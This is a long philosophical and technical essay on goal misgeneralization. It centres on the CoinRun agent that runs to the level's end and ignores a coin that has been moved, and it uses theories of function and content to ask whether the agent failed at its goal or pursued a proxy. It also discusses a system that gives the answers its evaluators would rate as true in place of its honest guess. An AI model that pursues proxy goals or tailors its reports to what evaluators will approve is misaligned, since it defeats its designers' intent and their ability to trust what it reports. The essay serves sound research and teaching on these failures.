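# Goal misgeneralization: failure at a goal or pursuit of a proxy goal

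## What it means to have a goal and to fail at it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays competent in new conditions but earns little reward, because it acts as if it had some objective other than the one its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues described the standard case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

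There are four ways to describe what the agent did. It may have had the goal of reaching the coin and failed by going to the wrong place. It may have succeeded at a different goal, reaching the right-hand end, which had always brought it to the coin during training. It may have a goal with no determinate content, so that there is no fact about whether the goal is to reach the coin or the right-hand end. Or it may have no goal, only a disposition to move right, like a wind-up toy's disposition to walk forwards.

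People who write about the experiment tend to mix the first two descriptions. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues called the policy capable and goal-directed, then added, "Yet it still fails!" The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the case among the ways a model can come to have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Both descriptions can be right if the agent fails by the designers' standard and succeeds by its own, but this assumes that it has a standard of its own and that somebody knows what it is.

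Whether an agent has failed at its goal or pursued a proxy affects how to correct it. Better information would help an agent that seeks coins but is wrong about where to find them, while an agent that seeks the right-hand end of a level would only use that information to get there faster. Langosco and colleagues thought competent pursuit of the wrong goal was more dangerous than incompetence, which causes accidents, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

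### Training, reward and a change of conditions

The CoinRun agent is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a move. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. The agent learned this policy through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses reward; nobody wrote the policy by hand. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) gives the example of a bird that pecks at things as it explores, finds red pellets tasty, and learns to pick them out to eat. The taste is the reward, and "peck when a red pellet is in view" is the policy.

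For an artificial agent, the reward is a number received after each move. It does not indicate which move would have been correct. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that moves leading to more reward over a whole run become more likely. It also credits earlier moves for later reward, so a jump that earns nothing itself becomes more likely if reward tends to follow.

The reward number also doesn't show what it was given for. If everything red the bird met was also round, and everything round was also red, then pecking at red things and pecking at round things would have brought the same meals. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were likewise coextensive in CoinRun's training, meaning that every episode that met either goal met both. Touching the coin was the intended objective, the one the designers had in mind when they set the reward, but their intention affected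 the network only through the number.

Problems arise when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training. Machine-learning researchers call the new conditions "out of distribution". Suppose a woman has driven to the same office for ten years and, on the Monday after her firm moves, drives without error to the old building. Ice on the road would instead have impaired her driving without changing her destination. Her goal was clearly to get to work, because she turns round and sets off for the new address when she realizes her mistake. The CoinRun agent's goal is less clear, because it often runs straight past the coin.

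### What would satisfy a goal

In philosophy, the content of a mental state is what the state is about. The content of a belief determines what would make the belief true, and the content of a desire or goal determines what would satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a desire for chocolate, which a bar of chocolate satisfies and a carrot does not. Satisfaction in this sense is not a feeling, so if someone who wants chocolate gets a carrot instead, their desire for chocolate goes unsatisfied however much they enjoy the carrot.

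An agent fails at a goal when it acts on the goal without bringing about what would satisfy it, so we can't say whether the CoinRun agent failed until we say what its goal was about. Its behavior only partly settles that question. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states in passing a classic principle that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in a way that will bring that thing about if its beliefs are true. If the agent believes that coins are at the right-hand end, as they always had been, then a desire for coins would lead it to run right. A desire for the right-hand end would also lead it to run right, without any false belief. The principle allows both readings because the same behavior can always be explained by a different desire paired with a different belief.

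When the evidence doesn't settle what someone means, there may be a fact we haven't learned yet, or there may be no fact to learn. Suppose a small child has used the word "doggy" only for the family spaniel, and her parents wonder whether she means that one animal or dogs in general. If she does mean one of the two and they just haven't heard enough from her to tell, her meaning is underdetermined by the evidence. If nothing in her head or her history favours either meaning, her meaning is indeterminate, and there is no fact for more evidence to uncover. Hearing what she calls a poodle would settle the question in the first case. In the second, her answer would be a new step in how she uses the word and would reveal nothing about what it meant the week before.

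AI researchers often write as though an agent's goal were merely underdetermined, meaning that the agent has a particular goal but its behaviour doesn't show which. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), two goals may be impossible to tell apart by behaviour during training and yet lead to different behaviour outside it. A blog post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, discusses which of the several goals that fit an agent's behaviour it might have adopted, and whether training favours simple ones. Those questions make sense if the agent has adopted one of these goals, but moving the coin leaves the same doubt about that as the walk past the poodle did.

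### Functions

One way to answer the question is to look at what the agent's states are for. An item's selected-effect function is the effect for which evolution, learning or a similar process kept or copied it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a function of the heart, because hearts exist today as a result of ancestral hearts pumping blood.

This notion is useful here because it allows an item to have a function it cannot perform. The pineal gland, in the brain, has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical man, Joe, whose pineal gland has internal damage and secretes none. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because the function comes from what such glands did in the past. If function depended only on what Joe's gland can do now, there would be no grounds for calling it defective.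 An item can also have a function it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, as Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, but fertilization is still their function.

In this account, learning can give things functions, as evolution does. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who did much to develop the account, meant it to cover learned behaviours, customs, words and artifacts as well as bodily organs. As *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) presents her view, if an animal repeats a behaviour because it earned a reward, the function of the behaviour is to get that reward. Training a neural network looks like the same type of process, since it preserves the settings that had good effects and changes the rest. Butlin grants that the analogy is imperfect, because natural selection works on populations and learning on a single system, but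 he thinks it is close enough for a trained network to have functions. He also holds that having a function isn't enough for having a goal, since a heart has a function but isn't an agent.

### Three things "going wrong" can mean

A heart malfunctions when disease damages its muscle so badly that it can no longer pump. In a second case, the muscle is sound and pumping well, but a clot blocks an artery and the blood does not circulate. This heart is intact but lacks its normal conditions, which are the surroundings in which past hearts did the work that natural selection preserved them for. In a third case, the heart pumps and the blood circulates, but a surgeon needs the heart to stay still while she repairs a valve. Neither the heart nor its surroundings are at fault then, because the heart is doing its own job and the surgeon needs it to do something else.

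Cofnas gives a good natural example of a sound trait failing because its environment changed. Peppered moths in England were nearly all white with black spots, which hid them against lichen-covered trees. Factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark. The moths developed as before, but their colouring no longer hid them.

Nobody damaged the CoinRun agent between training and test, and it ran and jumped competently in both, so it did not malfunction in the sense of breaking. The dispute is over whether it resembles the moth or the surgeon's patient. If the function of its running right was to get the coin, then the researchers changed its environment as the factories changed the moths', and it failed. If the function was to reach the right-hand end, the agent succeeded, but at something other than what the researchers wanted.

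Philosophers of biology disagree about whether a healthy heart fails at anything when a clot blocks circulation. Millikan distinguishes failing to perform a function from malfunctioning, because many sound traits depend on environmental conditions that are not always met. Fagerberg and Garson reject this distinction in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*. They argue that the heart's function is only its most immediate effect, pumping, and that circulation is a further benefit that depends on the arteries. A heart pumping against a clot therefore performs its function fully. Garson had earlier used an unplugged toaster as an example of a sound device that fails to do its job. He and Fagerberg now argue that a toaster's job is to heat its coils when someone presses the lever *and* the current is on, so an unplugged toaster that stays cold is doing what it should.

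They admit that, on their view, a physiologist is strictly wrong to say that a motor neuron has the function of contracting a muscle, so they have to read the remark as shorthand. But their view gives a clear rule for finding the faulty part. A mechanic who counted "making the car go" as the function of every component would have to call the whole engine faulty whenever one piece broke.

Fagerberg and Garson's hardest case is much like CoinRun. A newly hatched gosling forms a lasting image of the first large moving thing it sees, then follows whatever matches that image. Usually that thing is its mother, but suppose it is a porcupine. Jerome Wakefield, who writes on the concept of mental disorder, thinks something in the gosling is now dysfunctional, since it would go on seeking porcupines even with its mother standing next to it. Fagerberg and Garson ask which part is dysfunctional, because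 the imprinting mechanism recorded what was in front of the gosling and the image now steers it towards the thing depicted. They suspect that people see a defect because porcupines make bad parents, and that fewer would see one if the gosling had imprinted on a kind human who fed it.

That suspicion may also apply to the CoinRun agent, which people naturally judge by the designers' wish for coins. But the parallel is imperfect, because the unlucky gosling never reached its mother by following, whereas the agent repeatedly reached the coin by running, and the reward for the coin is why the running persisted.

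### Content from function

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that tie the content of a state to functions of this historical kind. Papineau gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, the monkeys look up. The call exists because looking up is useful when there is an eagle about, so it means "eagle", even if most of the calls are false alarms over clouds and aeroplanes. The same reasoning applies to states inside a single animal's head. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on this approach, a state has its content because systems of that kind evolved to use it to guide successful behaviour, and that its content depends on what it does under normal conditions. Roughly, then, the content of a desire or a goal is the result it has the function of producing.

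Donald Davidson imagined "Swampman", an exact physical double of himself that comes into existence by pure accident. Standard versions of teleosemantics tie content to history, so they imply that Swampman, who has no past, has no beliefs or desires, even though Davidson's friends would notice no difference. Many people find this very hard to accept. Some defenders of teleosemantics reply that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs and desires is mistaken, while others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adopt an account of function that does not depend on history. The objection has less force for the CoinRun agent than for most imagined cases, because the agent has a history of learning.

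Explaining what a thought is about by its function allows for error, because an item can have a function and not perform it. Suppose instead that a thought is about whatever causes it. If Joan sees a small fox in poor light and thinks "cat", the content of her thought would have to be "cat or small fox", since a fox caused it. Her thought would then be true, and every other mistake would become true in the same way. A state that cannot be wrong represents nothing in particular. The error must also belong to the state itself, without an outside interpreter having to judge it wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online essay about reading the internal states of language models, describes this requirement as misrepresenting "by its own lights".

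A goal must also be something an agent can fail to reach. If we infer the CoinRun agent's goal only from where it ends up, we will conclude that it succeeded wherever it ends up. The claim that it succeeded at a different goal and the claim that it failed therefore both need support from something besides the test run, such as its training or inner workings.

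## The CoinRun experiment and the definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game from Procgen. Procgen is a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so that an agent can't do well by memorizing a handful of them. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and there are no other rewards or penalties. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and in all of them the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

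For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach, and they had not trained the agent on such levels. The game continues if the agent runs past the coin and reaches the right-hand end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In the sample videos on their website for the paper, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, heads for the end, and earns no reward before time runs out. Another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), includes a picture of the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

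### Counting the failures

A low score on the test levels might only mean that the agent could no longer play, so Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They measured capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end, on levels like those in training. They measured goal misgeneralization, in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end, on levels with a randomly placed coin.

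Even an agent that ignores coins will pick some up, because a coin sometimes lies in its path. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than that. Shah and colleagues found that their agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible. In the 2023 replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent could have done better because it was weakly drawn to coins, or just because it died less often. Either way, the coin had very little effect on where the agent went.

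Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found a possible reason in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after making a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, which would mean the network did not detect that the coin had moved.

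The failure was also easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin at test, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it then went for coins anywhere. Once a few training levels place the coin away from the right-hand end, agents that respond to the coin earn more reward than agents that only head for the end.

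Langosco and colleagues were cautious about what goal the original agent was pursuing, noting that it might, for instance, have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall. They ran further tests, including one with a wall that the character could pass through, and the results favoured "move right". For their purposes, it was enough that some plausible proxy goal existed.

### Agents and devices

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent whose goal has misgeneralized "appears to optimize a different reward" from the intended one. This different reward is called the behavioural objective. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they borrowed a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

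The method starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain a thing either by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Physics is the better explanation for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. The agent explanation is better for a neural network that plays the board game Go, because the network's mechanism is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature drops below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

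Orseau and colleagues turned this into a comparison of predictions. They define a device as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right", and an agent as something that chooses its moves, with occasional lapses, to get as much as possible of some reward. An observer records a trajectory, the whole sequence of situations and moves in a run, and calculates how probable it is under each kind of explanation.

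No one knows in advance which reward the agent would be pursuing, so the observer considers many. Each candidate R gets a prior, which is a probability assigned before seeing the run. The observer then computes how probable the run would be for an agent pursuing R, and adds up the results, weighted by the priors:

P(run | agents) = sum over all rewards R of P(run | R) × prior(R)

Langosco and colleagues call this the agent mixture. The device mixture has the same form, with rules d in place of rewards:

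P(run | devices) = sum over all rules d of P(run | d) × prior(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization, on their formal definition, if its test reward is low and P(run | agents) is greater than P(run | devices) on average over its runs in the new conditions. Once the agent explanation has won, Bayes' rule gives a posterior, the updated probability of each candidate objective:

P(R | run) is proportional to P(run | R) × prior(R)

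The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 gridworld, where a marker moves one square at a time. The candidate objectives were the accessible squares, all with the same prior. The table gives the results for four kinds of run. The middle columns show negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better prediction.

| Kind of run | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
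|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, marker goes to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, marker goes to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Marker starts somewhere new and wanders at random (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, marker goes to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the gap of 15.9 in the second row means the misgeneralizing run is about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Random wandering is hard to predict under either explanation, but the device mixture predicts it slightly better.

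This shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but not that the CoinRun agent is one of them. The researchers generated the gridworld runs with simple rules, such as taking the shortest path to the old goal square, rather than with trained policies. They didn't compute the mixtures for CoinRun, and they concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The conclusion about CoinRun is therefore based on the counts and on watching the agent play.

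The result also depends on which devices are included in the comparison. The gridworld devices could detect only the type of square ahead and the direction of their last move. They could not tell where they were on the board, so reaching a fixed place from any starting point was hard for them. In CoinRun, though, a simple device that keeps right and jumps when something is in the way can get far, as the crude baseline program suggests. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer. They write that every physical system can be described both as an agent and as a device, and that the probability reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

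### When two objectives predict the same run

Suppose an observer who has seen only training levels considers three objectives for the CoinRun agent, with prior probabilities of 0.3 for reaching the coin, 0.6 for reaching the right-hand end, and 0.1 for staying near the start. The agent then runs right, clears the obstacles and reaches the end, where the coin is. Suppose this exact run has a probability of 0.02 under each of the first two objectives and 0.001 under the third.

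Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.006, 0.012 and 0.0001. Dividing these by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.33, 0.66 and 0.01. Staying near the start is now very unlikely, but the right-hand end is still exactly twice as probable as the coin, because both priors were multiplied by the same factor of 0.02. A thousand more runs of this kind would leave that ratio unchanged. An observer who began with the coin at 0.6 and the right-hand end at 0.3 would finish just as confident of the opposite answer. These observers can learn from training runs that they are watching an agent, but their preference for one of the two objectives comes entirely from their priors.

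A test level can distinguish the two goals. Suppose the agent runs past a coin it could easily have taken, which a coin-seeker would do with probability 0.0001 and an end-seeker with probability 0.02. The odds that the agent is seeking the right-hand end rather than the coin then rise from 2:1 to 400:1.

But that result assumes that a coin-seeker would go to the coin, and one with a false belief about where coins are would not. In the gridworld calculation, agents nearly always take the best move for their objective in the actual world, which excludes an agent with the right goal and a false belief. Orseau and colleagues' general version allows agents with imperfect models of the world. If the candidates included such agents, running past the coin would be weaker evidence that the agent was not seeking it.

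Langosco and colleagues mention another way to get P(run | R), which is to train an agent on R with a reinforcement-learning algorithm and see what it does, but they set it aside as intractable. If the training levels all have the coin at the right-hand end, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end are given at the same moments, so training on either would produce the same sort of agent. Both objectives would then predict the run past the coin equally well, and even the test level would not change the prior odds. The posterior can therefore strongly favor the right-hand end or match the prior, depending on how one defines an agent with a given objective.

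### What the definition leaves open about inner states

The definition concerns behaviour only. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to mean goal-directed, optimizing behaviour, and they state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", in which a trained network carries out an optimization process of its own, for example by searching through possible plans for the one that best meets some internal objective. The CoinRun agent might do this, or it might only have learned to press right. Either would satisfy the definition if the runs looked goal-directed enough. Orseau and colleagues say that even an entirely reactive system can strongly invite a description in terms of goals, as the Go-playing network illustrates.

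*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a somewhat more demanding test to CoinRun, based on a formal definition of intention. The test changes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. With the coin directly in front of it, the standard agent still heads for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy of going there. An agent trained with coins in many places does change course, so on this definition it intended to get the coin. The test separates the two agents without any prior over objectives, but it too relies on how an agent behaves when the coin moves. It remains unsettled which state inside the network, if any, is about coins or ends of levels.

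### Defining misgeneralization by capabilities

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without mixtures, and their definition covers any learning system, not only those that learn from reward. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with training a model from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended objective requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with that objective. They state that the model needn't have an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it.

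Shah and colleagues illustrate the definition with a program that books flights and is trained on Alice's past choices. She once chose a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a night flight with one stop at 4 and a day flight with one stop at 8. She dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. But a program that avoids stops and favours expensive night flights would have made the same choice. When offered several non-stop flights, it would pick the one Alice would least want. They add that the program's behaviour is also consistent with many other goals, such as one that values price at 0.999 instead of 1, but they treat these as irrelevant for their purposes. They accept in general that several goals may be consistent with what a model does in one setting, so their definition doesn't require the model to have a single "real" goal.

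Shah and colleagues' main addition to Langosco and colleagues' definition is the requirement that the model be capable of the intended task. If the test coin lay somewhere the agent had never learned to reach, running past it would be a failure of capability. It's less clear than it looks whether the CoinRun agent meets this requirement. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the network doesn't represent the coin, tuning it to collect coins might mean training it to detect them, and it's unclear how quick that would be. Shah and colleagues describe agents trained with wider coin placement in their replication, but no attempt to tune the original agent.

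Their other examples show how broad the definition is. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still asked a question, such as "What's 6?". Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering. In another example, agents learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in episodes of only 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, though not as consistently as an agent that always preferred shields would. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended objective and the fully misgeneralized one.

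Both definitions also need some standard of doing badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, note that a result can fall short of the best possible one and still be beneficial. They therefore count a result as detrimental only if it is worse for the designer than having no agent. By that standard the CoinRun agent does no harm, since an unplayed game also earns 0. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that does worse than nothing. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the partner with one that chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and its reward fell steadily, even though the agent could observe that reward throughout.

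### How rare the telling levels can be

The 2% result raises the question of how few levels with a moved coin would still be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) answers it for a general setting. The paper sorts levels by how two reward functions are related: the intended objective, which it calls the true goal, and a proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective, so training there never discourages the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than a set amount, C, below the best possible on the intended objective. Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training and a larger fraction β of deployment.

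Ordinary training tries to maximize average reward but only gets close. Their first theorem concerns training that stops within a margin ε of the best possible average, with the return scaled to run from 0 to 1. If α is no greater than ε, then some policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy in deployment and misses the best result on the intended objective by more than β × C. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if 2% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.02) and training stops within 0.05 of the best average (ε = 0.05), the policy falls within the margin. In a deployment where every level is distinguishing (β = 1) and C is 0.8, it loses more than 0.8 out of a possible 1.

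The theorem establishes that misgeneralization is possible, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they don't model which policy training would favour.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks levels to maximize regret, the gap between a policy's result on a level and the best achievable result there. An agent that ignores the intended objective would therefore meet more and more of the levels where doing so increases its regret most. Their second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best result on the intended objective in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This holds because the policy sees the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.

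They tested this on maze games with a mouse, varying α from 0.001% to 10%. In one game the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. A third game involves keys and chests. With ordinary training, the agent misgeneralized in the corner game until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while in the dish game about 1% was enough to prevent this. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold, and Langosco and colleagues had not tried smaller non-zero fractions. In the corner game, all the adversarial methods were robust at 1%. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the true best score for each, was robust in all three games at every non-zero fraction tested. But when it estimated the best score from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

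The second theorem assumes that the designers can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there, but either assumption may fail. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an AI that answers questions about things its developers can't observe. For example, a weather-reporting system might give its real best guess about whether the sun was shining, or it might give the answer that its evaluators would rate as true. The developers can check its answers only against the same measurements, so their feedback can't depend directly on the sunshine itself. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. An adversary that chooses levels would not help here, because the developers could not reward the right answer where the two policies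 differed.

### From one moved coin to many comparisons

The CoinRun test compares one pair of candidate objectives. Brown and Young (2026) tested many more pairs in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and gave some of them a second stage of training with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair.

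The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects in this way. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the object from the first stage, even when the new object lacked them.

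The researchers then built a small model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. The model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences. These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run per history.

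An agent trained on red crosses is also drawn to other objects, to degrees that depend on which features they share with a red cross and how much weight training gave each feature. The scores describe this better than naming the goal "red crosses", "crosses" or "red things" does, but they don't settle whether anything in the network is about crosses.

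## The case that the agent fails at the goal its training gave it

An agent's behavior in new levels can show what attracts it without settling what its goal is, so the case that the CoinRun agent failed at its own goal also has to rely on how it was trained. The argument is that training strengthened the agent's tendency to run right because running right brought it to the coin, so getting the coin is what that tendency is for. On the test levels, the agent ran right and often missed the coin, so by this argument it failed at its goal.

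### How reward changes the network

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network affects another. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with a policy-gradient method, which changes the weights according to the reward that followed each move. The simplest such method uses this rule:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

The symbol θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses move a when the screen shows s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to shift the weights to raise this probability fastest. G is the total reward that came after the move, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The rule makes the agent more likely to repeat a move on the same screen, and the change is bigger when more reward followed the move.

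Suppose a single weight θ decides between left and right, and the probability of going right is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When θ is 0, the agent goes right half the time, and the gradient for going right is one minus that probability, or 0.5. If the agent goes right and receives a reward of 10, and α is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the probability of going right to about 0.62. A second rewarded move to the right takes it to about 0.71. If the agent had gone left and earned nothing, the weight would not have changed, because G would have been 0. Practical versions of the rule subtract the expected reward from G, so a run that earns less than expected makes its moves less likely.

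Because G includes reward that arrives later, the rule also strengthens an early jump over a monster. Other algorithms pass the credit back one step at a time. Butlin describes Q-learning, which a well-known system used to learn Atari games. The algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward to expect after making move a in situation s, and corrects it by this amount:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

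R is the reward that has just arrived, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best next move, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and the system makes each correction in full. The move that touches the coin gets an estimate of 10. On the next run, the move before it gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and on the run after that, the move one step earlier gets 8.1.

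Touching the coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, whichever method a designer uses. Every change that made the agent run to the right therefore resulted from coins it touched or missed.

### Learning as a kind of selection

A history of this kind resembles natural selection, and Butlin finds five elements that the two processes share. The table lists them, with CoinRun as the example of learning.

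| Element | Natural selection | CoinRun training |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features persist or change | A population and its traits | The network and its weights |
| An environment | The habitat | The levels of the game |
| Inputs from the environment | The conditions that each generation faces | The pixels on the screen |
| Outputs that affect the environment | What organisms with those traits do | The agent's moves |
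| Feedback that determines which features persist | How many offspring the organisms leave | The reward and the next screen |

Butlin calls processes of this kind norm-generating, meaning only that they create a standard by which something can do well or badly. A glacier also interacts with its surroundings, but no such process produced it, so there is nothing it is supposed to do.

Something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the example of a leak in a gas hose that lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people is not the leak's function. Nicholas Shea, whose theory of representation Butlin draws on, excludes such cases by specifying which kinds of process can give something a function. These include natural selection and learning from feedback, because both build complex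 systems that bring about outcomes robustly, often by using representations. Butlin adds that every real learning process itself has a function, which it gets from evolution or from a designer, whereas no comparable process produced the gas leak.

Shea calls an outcome robust if a system produces it from a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. The CoinRun agent easily passes part of this test, since it reached the coin in levels with many different obstacles. But the coin was always in the same kind of position. A critic could say that the coin's position is exactly the condition that matters if the outcome is getting the coin, and that the agent robustly reaches the right-hand end instead. Shea's requirement can't be used to choose between these two outcomes until someone specifies which conditions are relevant.

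### One network is not a population

Natural selection usually needs many individuals, some of which leave more copies than others. CoinRun training repeatedly modifies a single network, so it may involve no selection, and the network may not get a function from selection.

Part of this objection concerns copying. Garson argues in *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016) that a trait can get its function by helping its bearer to be retained, even if the bearer doesn't reproduce. But he still requires a population, which he defines in *Functions and Populations* (2024) as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. The CoinRun network isn't part of such a population.

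There may be a population inside the training process, though. Papineau describes learning as a differential "reproduction" of thoughts and behaviours during one individual's life. During training the agent made an enormous number of moves, and the ones that led to reward became more frequent. The probabilities of the possible moves on a given screen add up to 1, so when running right becomes more likely, standing still becomes less likely. On this view the competitors are ways of moving, and each new run to the right is something like a copy of earlier ones. That partly satisfies even those followers of Millikan who think that only copies can have functions.

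Another reply is that selection doesn't need a population. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) describes a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who tried a random combination every second would need about 10^25 years to find a given phrase, but only about ten minutes if they kept each wheel in place once it showed the right letter. The second search is faster because correct letters stay in place while the rest keep changing, even though there is only one lock and nobody copies it. Arthur concludes that a thing undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation is slow enough not to destroy earlier gains.

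Arthur counts a neural network as one of these things. Weights that do badly produce large gradients and soon change, while weights close to the best values hardly move, and a small step size preserves what the network has gained. Calling this variation random is a little strained, because gradients, unlike genetic mutations, point towards improvement. Reinforcement learning fits better than other kinds of training, because the agent chooses its moves partly by chance and the outcome affects which ones it repeats.

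But Arthur's recipe is broad enough to apply to the sex ratio of a single population and the amount of sunlight a planet reflects. He says his account may include too many processes, and he doesn't claim that everything it includes has a function. The recipe shows that one network can accumulate adaptations, which answers the objection about populations, but the claim that those adaptations are *for* something still depends on the arguments of Butlin and Shea.

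Some theorists go further and claim that evolution and machine learning have the same mathematics. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where Δθ is the change in the traits or weights. The force f is the slope of performance, meaning how quickly it improves as θ changes. M rescales the step, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In a population, M measures how much individuals differ from one another. As they become more alike, the population's slopes turn into ordinary gradients, and the equation then describes the change in a single set of weights. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a closer link still, in which a class of evolutionary algorithms becomes strictly equivalent, in the limit, to the standard method of training neural networks.

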